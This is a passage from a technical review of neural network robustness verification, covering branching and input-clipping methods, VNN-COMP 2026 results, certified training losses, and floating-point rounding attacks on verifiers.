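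Lookahead raised the number of problems that α,β-CROWN solved from 617 to 619, out of 1,072 across six image networks. For problems that needed splitting, the average solving time fell by 8% to 22%, depending on the network. The paper's speedup column gives 15% to 24%, which doesn't match the average times it reports for each network. The effect was larger in one test with Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, where the number of solved problems rose from 30 to 47. Lookahead cut Marabou's time on a hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds but raised it on an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

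Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, take the input that minimises the failed linear bound and run the real network on it. If the network misclassifies it, the search ends. Otherwise the relaxation must be too loose at that point. To find the neuron responsible, their branching rule multiplies the height of each neuron's upper line above its true output by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. The rule ignores errors from lower lines because α-CROWN can already adjust their slopes.

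In the example network, the first linear bound is 0.5 − x1. It is lowest wherever x1 = 1, and the rule happens to use the point with x2 = −1. The real margin there is 0.5, so this point is not a counterexample. The line for h1 gives 1 although h1 is 0, while the line for h2 gives its true value of 2, so the rule splits on h1. In the "on" case, the bound is lowest at x1 = x2 = 1, where the line for h2 is too high by 1, so the rule splits on h2 next.

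A neuron with a wide input range isn't necessarily a good choice to split. Li and colleagues compare one neuron whose input runs from −2 to 18 with another whose input runs from −4 to 4. If the bound is lowest where the first neuron's input is 8 and the second's is 0, the upper line is 1 too high for the first neuron and 2 too high for the second.

They tested the rule in α,β-CROWN. The table gives the average number of branches per problem, with the average time in brackets.

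| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues' rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The new rule clearly beats BaBSR on two networks and does worse on the other two. FSB needs the fewest branches on all four and is the fastest on three. Since FSB is α,β-CROWN's standard rule, according to Davis and colleagues, the new rule would mainly help on networks like the first. A few hard problems dominate these averages. The median is at most 52 branches for every rule and network, so the choice of rule hardly matters on most problems.

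### Splitting and clipping the input region

A verifier can also split the range of an input, for example by treating x1 below 0 and x1 above 0 separately. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. It is infeasible for images, because halving the range of every value in a 3,072-value image once would create 2³⁰⁷² cases.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shrinks the input region without creating new cases. A linear lower bound on the margin proves safety wherever it is positive, so the verifier only needs to search the rest of the region. In the example, the bound 0.5 − x1 is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5. A counterexample could exist only where x1 is between 0.5 and 1, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the input region.

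In the smaller region, the inputs to both hidden neurons run from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. The upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and adding the two lines gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \le 1.6\,x_1 + 0.8 \le 2.4$$

The margin is therefore at least 0.1, which certifies the input without any split.

In general, if the lowest value of the linear bound is −D and input k has coefficient a_k, the verifier can discard every value of that input more than D/|a_k| from its most harmful value. Here D is 0.5 and the coefficient of x1 is −1, so only values of x1 within 0.5 of 1 remain. On images each pixel usually has a small coefficient, so this clipping can shorten a pixel's range only when the bound is already close to zero. *Clip-and-Verify* also uses linear constraints, including the conditions from earlier splits, to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons directly.

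Clipping is now part of α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) quotes the verifier's developers as saying that it cut problem size and running time by more than half when they verified Lyapunov functions, which show that a controller keeps a system stable. Such problems tend to have few inputs, so we can't infer from this result how much clipping speeds up the certification of image classifiers.

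### What splitting added in VNN-COMP 2026

SuperSimple, the minimal entrant from the first section, doesn't split, and it gets its bounds only from CROWN and α-CROWN. It produced 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,982. The difference gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds.

A fairer comparison counts only the 16 of 24 benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues list SuperSimple results. On those, α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties and SuperSimple proved 34% as many, compared with 27% across all 24.

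The choice of problems also put SuperSimple at a disadvantage. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks excluded the images that CROWN could certify easily, and SuperSimple proved nothing on either. Without these two benchmarks, its share rises to 41%.

The totals hide large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 150 | 120 | 121 |
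| CORA, small image classifiers | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100, easy images removed | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet, easy images removed | 200 | 0 | 139 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 0 | 27 |

On the malware networks, splitting and all the other refinements in α,β-CROWN together added one proof. On the last benchmark in the table, SuperSimple's attack found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN found, but its bounds were not tight enough to prove anything.

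The two tools differ in more than splitting. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, and mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, and it ran on a GPU while SuperSimple ran on CPUs. Many of the properties also don't concern robustness, such as limits on the errors of a power-grid model and on the predictions of a database index. The counts therefore don't measure verified accuracy or how much splitting improves it.

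Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points and proved 1,947 properties, 35 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which researchers have developed over several years and which scored 2,344.0. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, scored 1,813.6. Most of Vibecheck's techniques were already known, including zonotopes, slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming, but its developers think its GPU search may be new.

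### Timeouts and the order of two networks

In practice, even a complete verifier runs with a time limit. In the competition, the limits were often short, such as 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100. An input stays undecided if the verifier runs out of time, so verified accuracy depends on the time limit as well as on the network and the verifier.

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how much this can matter. It uses six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify, including the two CIFAR-10 networks from the first section. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test inputs for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. "Wide" networks have the same design as their counterparts but wider layers. The figures are percentages of the test inputs.

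| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Verified | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81 to 30.17 |
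| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35 to 32.36 |

The upper limits in the last column are correct only if the verifier decided every input that didn't time out. The competition report doesn't give the number of counterexamples, but it lists each network's 10,000 inputs as either finished within 1,000 seconds or timed out, and it mentions no runs that finished without an answer. On that basis, every input that was neither verified nor timed out was misclassified from the start or had a counterexample.

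The ranges also overlap for the two new pairs, so the table doesn't show which network in any pair is more robust. The overlap is largest for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the verifier found counterexamples for about 10.9% of the inputs on the narrower network and 10.8% on the wider one, excluding inputs misclassified even without a perturbation. The wider network's lower verified accuracy therefore comes entirely from its extra timeouts.

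Suppose the same share p of the timed-out inputs is robust on both networks. The wider one is then more robust if

$$60.28 + 14.33\,p > 66.04 + 6.58\,p$$

which means that p is above about 74%. That is quite possible. On the small MNIST network that Liao and colleagues studied, at least 37 of the 50 images that α,β-CROWN left undecided were robust, which is also 74%. But that network was far smaller and had different training, so it is weak evidence about these two.

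The order of the other pairs is less uncertain. If the same share of timed-out inputs is robust on both networks, then whatever that share is, the narrower network is ahead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and the wider one is ahead on TinyImageNet. The order could change only if timed-out inputs were robust much more often on one network than on the other.

More computing time would narrow these ranges, but perhaps slowly. The six networks had 2,994 timeouts in total, which took almost 35 days of running time. The competition took 60 problems from these networks, deliberately including many slow ones, and allowed an average of six minutes for each. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck solved 33, and NeuralSAT, the next best, solved 20.

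## Training networks whose margins are easy to bound

Training can adjust a network's weights to make its margins easy to bound, whereas a verifier must work with the weights it is given. Certified training computes certified lower bounds on the margins during training and includes them in the loss, so the loss falls when the margins grow or when the gaps between the margins and their bounds shrink.

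### Certified bounds in the loss

Image classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Written in terms of the margins m_j over the rival classes, it is

$$L(m) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j}\Big)$$

and it falls whenever any margin grows. Robust training would ideally minimise the highest value this loss takes in the perturbation set, but computing that value is as hard as exact verification. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe the two usual substitutes. The adversarial loss is the loss at an input found by an attack, so it can't exceed the worst case. The verified loss uses certified lower bounds in place of the margins, so it can't be below the worst case.

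The example network has a single rival class. Its loss is 0.08 at the unperturbed margin of 2.5 and 0.47 at the worst-case margin of 0.5. The verified loss is 0.97 with linear bounds, which put the margin at no less than −0.5, and 1.70 with interval bounds, which put it at no less than −1.5. If the verified loss is below log 2, about 0.69, every lower bound on a margin must be positive, so the input is provably robust.

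To see what training on this loss does, multiply the weight of x2 by a number w between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + w\,x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - w\,x_2)$$

The worst-case margin is 0.5 for every such w, but the interval bound is 0.5 − 2w. Gradient descent on the interval loss therefore lowers w, and the interval bound certifies the input once w is below 0.25. The input was already robust, and training has only made this easier to prove. But the network now uses x2 much less, which will reduce accuracy if x2 helps to tell the classes apart.

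Linear bounds give 0.5 − w, so they certify the input as soon as w is below 0.5. In practice, training with tighter bounds has mostly produced worse networks, although by this reasoning it should let them keep more of what they have learned.

### Wong and Kolter's dual training and IBP training

Wong and Kolter trained networks on their dual bound in 2017. For each batch of images, they computed the margin bounds as in verification, without an LP solver, and then differentiated the resulting loss with respect to the weights. This method produced the networks in the convex barrier experiment that were trained against the relaxation and were much easier to certify than the PGD-trained ones.

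Gowal and colleagues instead used interval bounds, which take less computation. Interval training is unstable if it starts at the full radius, because the intervals widen quickly from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (*Certified Training*, 2022) found that most linear and convolutional layers in their networks widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100.

Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a radius of 0, where the interval bounds equal the ordinary margins, and raise it gradually to the target. Over the same period they shift weight from the ordinary loss to the verified one:

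$$(1 - \kappa)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{ver}}, \qquad \kappa \text{ rising from } 0 \text{ to } 0.5$$

The original schedule raised the radius over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. Shi and colleagues shortened it in 2021 by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too large, penalising interval growth, and adding batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer's neurons. De Palma and colleagues adopted these changes. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, they trained for one epoch on the ordinary loss, raised the radius over the next 80, and spent the remaining 79 at full radius.

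### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and verified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness separately, on an MNIST network with ordinary training, by plotting the share of certified images against the radius and taking the area under the curve. The last four columns below give verified accuracy in per cent for convolutional networks, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

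| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ, Wong–Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

Intervals are the loosest of the five, yet they give the best result in every column. The only exception in the study was a fully connected FashionMNIST network, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and intervals reached 40.4%.

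The comparison with hBox points to optimisation as the cause. hBox uses interval limits for unstable neurons but keeps the exact linear relation for stable ones, so it certifies every input that intervals certify on the same network. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with intervals. Since hBox does 3 to 9 points worse in the table, gradient descent must be failing to find good weights.

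### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues explain the failure with two properties of the verified loss. The first is continuity, which means a tiny change in the weights never makes the loss jump. They illustrate it with the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable constant. For any w from −1 to 1, the output's true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly 1.

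CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 0 when w is at most 0, which also gives a bound of 1. When w is positive, CROWN uses slope 1 and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0, and the gradient where w is negative does not reflect this drop. hBox has similar jumps where a neuron becomes stable.

DeepZ has no jumps, because its slope u/(u − l) changes smoothly. In this example its bound is

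$$\frac{1 + w^2}{2}$$

which is already a curve after a single ReLU. Jovanović and colleagues call the second property sensitivity. It is the highest degree of the polynomials, or ratios of polynomials, that describe how the bounds respond to a shift in the first layer's weights. For intervals and hBox it is 1 at any depth. For DeepZ and CROWN it can reach

$$2 \cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1}$$

where M is the width of the layers and B is two less than the number of linear layers. With five linear layers of 100 neurons, that is 5.4 billion. This is an upper limit, and the loss of a real network may be far simpler, but a function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

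Comparing five relaxations can't isolate the effect of these properties, because the methods also differ in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues came closer with an experiment that deliberately loosened interval training by widening every neuron's range by a fixed amount before each ReLU. They compared this with versions that widen the range by at most that amount, where the widening depends on the range and jumps as the range changes. The versions with jumps are strictly tighter.

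With a widening of 1, the continuous version reached a verified accuracy of 80.0% on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, so its tightness helped. The version with the most jumps averaged 57.0% and varied a lot between runs, even though its bounds were also tighter than the continuous version's. These results support the continuity explanation, at least for one small network with four runs per setting. The evidence on sensitivity is less direct.

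Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of their modifications outperformed intervals. One way to remove CROWN's jumps is to use slope 1 for the lower line even when a neuron is always off, but this makes the bounds much looser.

### Training with tighter bounds after all

The CROWN-IBP training method gets around part of the problem by mixing the two kinds of bound. Writing the lower bounds on the margins as m_IBP and m_CROWN-IBP, its loss is

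$$(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \kappa\,L\big((1-\beta)\,m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\big)$$

In the original schedule, β falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows, so training begins with the tighter bounds and ends with intervals. Kaulen and colleagues used an optimiser to set the final β. On CIFAR-10, the resulting value was almost zero at radius 8/255 but higher at 2/255. At 2/255, one retuned CROWN-IBP network reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% verified accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for a retuned network trained with intervals alone. At 8/255, training with intervals alone gave higher verified accuracy, 35.4% against 34.4%.

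Balauca and colleagues (2024) apply Gaussian smoothing to the loss itself, replacing its value at each point with its average over random shifts around that point. In the example above, smoothing over w would turn CROWN's sudden drop into a slope, so the gradient would reflect the drop before w reaches it. However, in their benchmark *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) still describe intervals as the most effective approximation for training.

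The paradox therefore comes from present optimisation methods, and even with them it doesn't always hold. On CIFAR-10, tighter bounds already help at the small radius if training mixes them with interval bounds. These results don't show tighter bounds beating interval bounds at the large radius.

### SABR and MTL-IBP

Most recent methods keep intervals but apply them less strictly. SABR, the method that Müller and colleagues introduced, computes intervals over only a small part of the perturbation set:

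1. Run PGD to find an input with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Take the attacked input as the centre of a box with this radius, moving the centre inwards if necessary so that the box stays inside the perturbation set.
4. Compute the interval loss over this box.

Suppose a colour value of 120 can move by up to 8 steps, λ is 0.25, and the attack has raised the value to 128. The small box has a radius of 2, so its centre moves back to 126 and it covers 124 to 128.

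A smaller box produces disproportionately tighter intervals. When a box is tiny, almost every ReLU is stable, so a ReLU layer multiplies the average radius by the share of neurons that are on. When a box is huge, almost every ReLU is unstable and the factor is about one half. If 20% of the neurons are on, six ReLU layers shrink a tiny box about 240 times as much as a huge one, relative to its starting size. Müller and colleagues prove that the average radius after a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the radius before it, provided that negative inputs to the neurons are more common than positive ones, as they observed in trained networks.

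MTL-IBP, one of the methods of De Palma and colleagues, uses the whole perturbation set but mixes the two losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

In the original example network, the adversarial loss is 0.47 if the attack finds the worst case, and the interval loss is 1.70. Mixing them with weight α on the interval loss gives 1.09 for α = 0.5 and 0.48 for α = 0.004. De Palma and colleagues used 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.004 at 2/255. Even a weight of 0.004 has an effect, because intervals on a network trained mainly against attacks can be hundreds of times too wide, making the interval loss very large.

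A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the attacked margins with the interval bounds before computing the loss. De Palma and colleagues call all of these losses "expressive" because a single parameter (λ in SABR) moves each of them continuously from the adversarial loss to the verified loss. When they tuned this parameter carefully for each method, the results were similar, so the exact formula seems to matter less than being able to choose the mixture.

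### Why branch and bound comes afterwards

A low SABR or MTL-IBP loss does not certify that a network is robust on an input, because both losses can be lower than the worst-case loss. The certificates are still sound, because a verifier computes them after training, using a method that is valid however the network was trained.

The training method affects which verifier is good enough. A network trained purely on intervals has bounds so tight that a fast method certifies most of its robust inputs. A network trained with a small α keeps more of its accuracy, but its intervals are loose, and many certificates need branch and bound. De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a verified accuracy of 51.4% with CROWN and intervals, and 63.2% with branch and bound. At 8/255, where α was 0.5, the figures are 34.6% and 35.4%.

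The best α therefore depends on the verifier. Training has to make the bounds just tight enough for branch and bound to close the remaining gap in the time available, and tightening them further lowers accuracy without any benefit. A larger radius leaves more work for branch and bound, so the best α is larger.

De Palma and colleagues found that the training loss closest to the true worst-case loss did not give the best combination of clean and robust loss. They estimated the worst case on 100 images with branch and bound. The networks with the best combination had training losses above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

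Networks trained with these methods take a long time to verify, and some inputs time out. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took 208 hours and led to the same conclusions about which settings were best. They recommend that researchers design training methods that make networks faster to verify instead of allowing ever longer time limits.

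### CTBench and the comparison of whole trade-offs

Papers on new training methods usually reported results for older methods taken from earlier papers, which had used other verifiers and less tuning. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to retrain the main methods in one code base, with the same seven-layer network and systematic tuning. They also corrected errors in how earlier code had handled batch normalisation. These changes improved the results of older methods too. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the verified error of interval training was 8% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best newer method in published results, but only 2.5% higher in CTBench.

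Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by one network each. Every method can trade clean accuracy for verified accuracy, so a single result depends on which trade-off was chosen. They instead search for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other. They try 300 settings per method and benchmark, score them with fast bounds, and then run α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best.

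The table compares CTBench with networks that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts to match it. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then verified accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and radius | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
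| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has been smaller than earlier papers suggested. The evidence is clearest at 8/255, where all four methods are within about a point of each other in verified accuracy, and plain interval training from 2018, with later improvements to its schedule, is still on the combined front. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in verified accuracy fell from 9.3 points in the original publications to 3.6 after retuning. On TinyImageNet, however, MTL-IBP's lead over interval training grew from 8.2 points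 to 9.1.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the training settings on the same images they used for evaluation. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search at 2/255 with a separate validation set, every front was worse.

CTBench also shows that loose bounds leave little of these networks' robustness uncertified. At 2/255, the interval-trained network classifies 56.10% of images correctly under attack, and branch and bound certifies 55.99%. For MTL-IBP the figures are 67.69% and 64.41%. A PGD-trained network of the same design may well be the most robust of the three, since it classifies 72.41% correctly under attack, but the verifier certified none of the ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each.

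The images that remain uncertified are largely the same for every method. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 452 were not certified at radius 0.3 on any of the six networks that Mao and colleagues compared. If the networks failed independently, almost no images would go uncertified on all six. Attacks succeed on more than 5% of images for each network, so most of these 452 are probably not robust, and a tighter bound wouldn't certify them.

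### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods published in 2026 are meant to give certifiable networks some of the accuracy of PGD-trained ones. Both use distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), here a PGD-trained network with the same architecture.

CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that compares the inputs to the student's last layer with the teacher's for the unperturbed image. For the student, the term uses a mixture of the values under attack and their interval bounds, weighted by the same α as the rest of the loss, so imitation and certification act on the same quantities.

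AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduce in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keeps the teacher away from the intervals:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}$$

P is a network's list of class probabilities, and KL measures how much the student's list differs from the teacher's. The student therefore learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the original. This sets a finite target for every margin. If the teacher assigns 90% to the correct class and 5% to a rival, the target margin is log(90/5), or about 2.9. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, because its loss keeps falling as the margins grow.

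Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then verified accuracy. The first two rows are averages over six training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 41.3 / 26.5 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

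Distillation clearly improves CC-IBP at the two smaller radii, raising verified accuracy by about one percentage point and clean accuracy by about two. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy exceeds the variation between runs.

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the state of the art in verified accuracy for ReLU networks on all their benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, the claim holds only against the CTBench figures, since the retuned MTL-IBP network certifies 2.5 points more. They also report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in an identical setup. But that setup used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist reached 59.8% in it, compared with 64.4% in its own paper. With each method's own settings, the difference is less than a point.

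At 8/255, SortNet, a different kind of network whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in the l-infinity norm by design, is ahead of all of these, with 54.8% clean and 40.4% verified accuracy. Its advantage disappears at 2/255, where it reaches 67.7% and 56.9%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

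### What interval-certifiable networks can represent

Interval bounds can't be exact for every function, since even the tighter triangle relaxation isn't exact for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. For example, when both inputs are between 0 and 1, interval bounds on the one-ReLU network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) give an upper bound of 2, but the true maximum is 1.

Approximation is another matter. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020, as Jovanović and colleagues report, that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as precisely as one likes. The same function shows how this can work. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into n steps and compute

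$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \min\big(1,\; r_k(x_1) + r_k(x_2)\big), \qquad r_k(x) = \min\big(1,\, \mathrm{ReLU}(nx - k)\big)$$

Each term indicates whether either input has passed step k, so the sum comes within 1/(2n) of the larger input. A ReLU network can compute it because min(1, a) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a). Raising an input never lowers the output along any path through the network, so no paths cancel and the interval bounds are exact. With n = 10, the error is at most 0.05 and the upper bound is 1 instead of 2. But this approximation needs 50 ReLUs, whereas the exact computation needed only one.

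The theorem therefore rules out one explanation for the low accuracy of interval-trained networks, that no accurate and certifiable network exists for a continuous target function. It doesn't guarantee that such a network is small or that gradient descent can find it. Width seems to help in practice. In a preliminary comparison of five architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues found very strong results for a wider version of the standard network, although the standard one also contributed to the fronts.

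### The cost in clean accuracy

Training for robustness reduces clean accuracy somewhat, and training for provable robustness reduces it more. The CTBench networks all have the same basic design, so comparing them roughly separates the two effects.

| Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.3 | 91.3 | 48.0 |
| PGD training | 88.7 | 78.7 | 46.8 |
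| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 54.3 | 36.0 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 48.5 | 26.8 |

At 2/255, PGD training lowers accuracy by 2.6 points and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 9.9. At 8/255, the drops are 12.6 and 24.4 points, so about two thirds of the total loss comes from making the robustness provable. Later methods have reduced this part of the loss on TinyImageNet, where CC-Dist's accuracy of 43.9% is about three points below that of the PGD-trained network.

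The network loses some accuracy because training shrinks useful weights that loosen the intervals, like w in the small example. Training also switches neurons off, since a neuron that stays off adds nothing to the width of the intervals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues found that none of the certified training methods kept as many neurons active as they seemed to need, whereas adversarial training adapted better.

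They also compared verified accuracy with the tightness of the intervals, where 1 again means exact. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with looser intervals always had higher verified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to 0. Branch and bound could make up for the looseness, so these networks didn't need tight intervals. At the large radii, this relationship did not hold. All the networks had much tighter intervals, and loosening them carelessly could lower verified accuracy.

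## Checking that reported certificates hold and can be compared

A verified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the certificates behind it are correct. Rounding errors and programming mistakes can produce false certificates. Even correct figures can be hard to compare, because researchers choose different test inputs, perturbation radii and time limits.

### Rounding errors on certified images

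Most proofs about networks treat every value as a real number, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to attack MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

They started with certified test images and dimmed each one until MIPVerify only just certified it, so that its worst-case margin was almost zero. They then used MIPVerify to find the perturbed image with the smallest margin, and randomly changed its pixels by about 10⁻⁷ until rounding errors made the margin negative.

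A test of five implementations of convolution on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 found adversarial images in 82 of the 320 cases. MIPVerify had certified a dimmed version of the image in every case. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would certify, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. Most test images should have margins much larger than the rounding errors. A loose bound also gives some accidental protection. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones.

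CROWN is still vulnerable if the attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one logit is always 10⁻⁷ and the other is the output of a ReLU that CROWN proves is always off. When the network runs, rounding can raise the ReLU's output above 10⁻⁷, which changes the prediction.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits rounding errors in the verifier's solver. *No Soundness in the Real World* reports that the network fooled MIPVerify and two other verifiers that use optimisation, but not DeepPoly, DeepZ or the 64-bit version of β-CROWN.

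### Verified networks that change when deployed

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the whole problem, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives 1. The order in which a computer adds a neuron's inputs can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images it handles at once.

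*No Soundness in the Real World* uses sums like this as hidden switches in an MNIST network. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU in PyTorch, classified 98.11% correctly when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

The experiment tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups, and all ten missed the switch that detects the precision. They also missed the hardest of the three switches that detect the order of additions, although it never triggered in any of the eight computing environments tested. Planting a switch requires control over the weights, so these attacks mainly concern people who must approve a network from an untrusted supplier.

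### Outward rounding and what it costs

The usual remedy for floating-point rounding error is outward rounding. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval contains the exact real value. DeepZ and DeepPoly do this.

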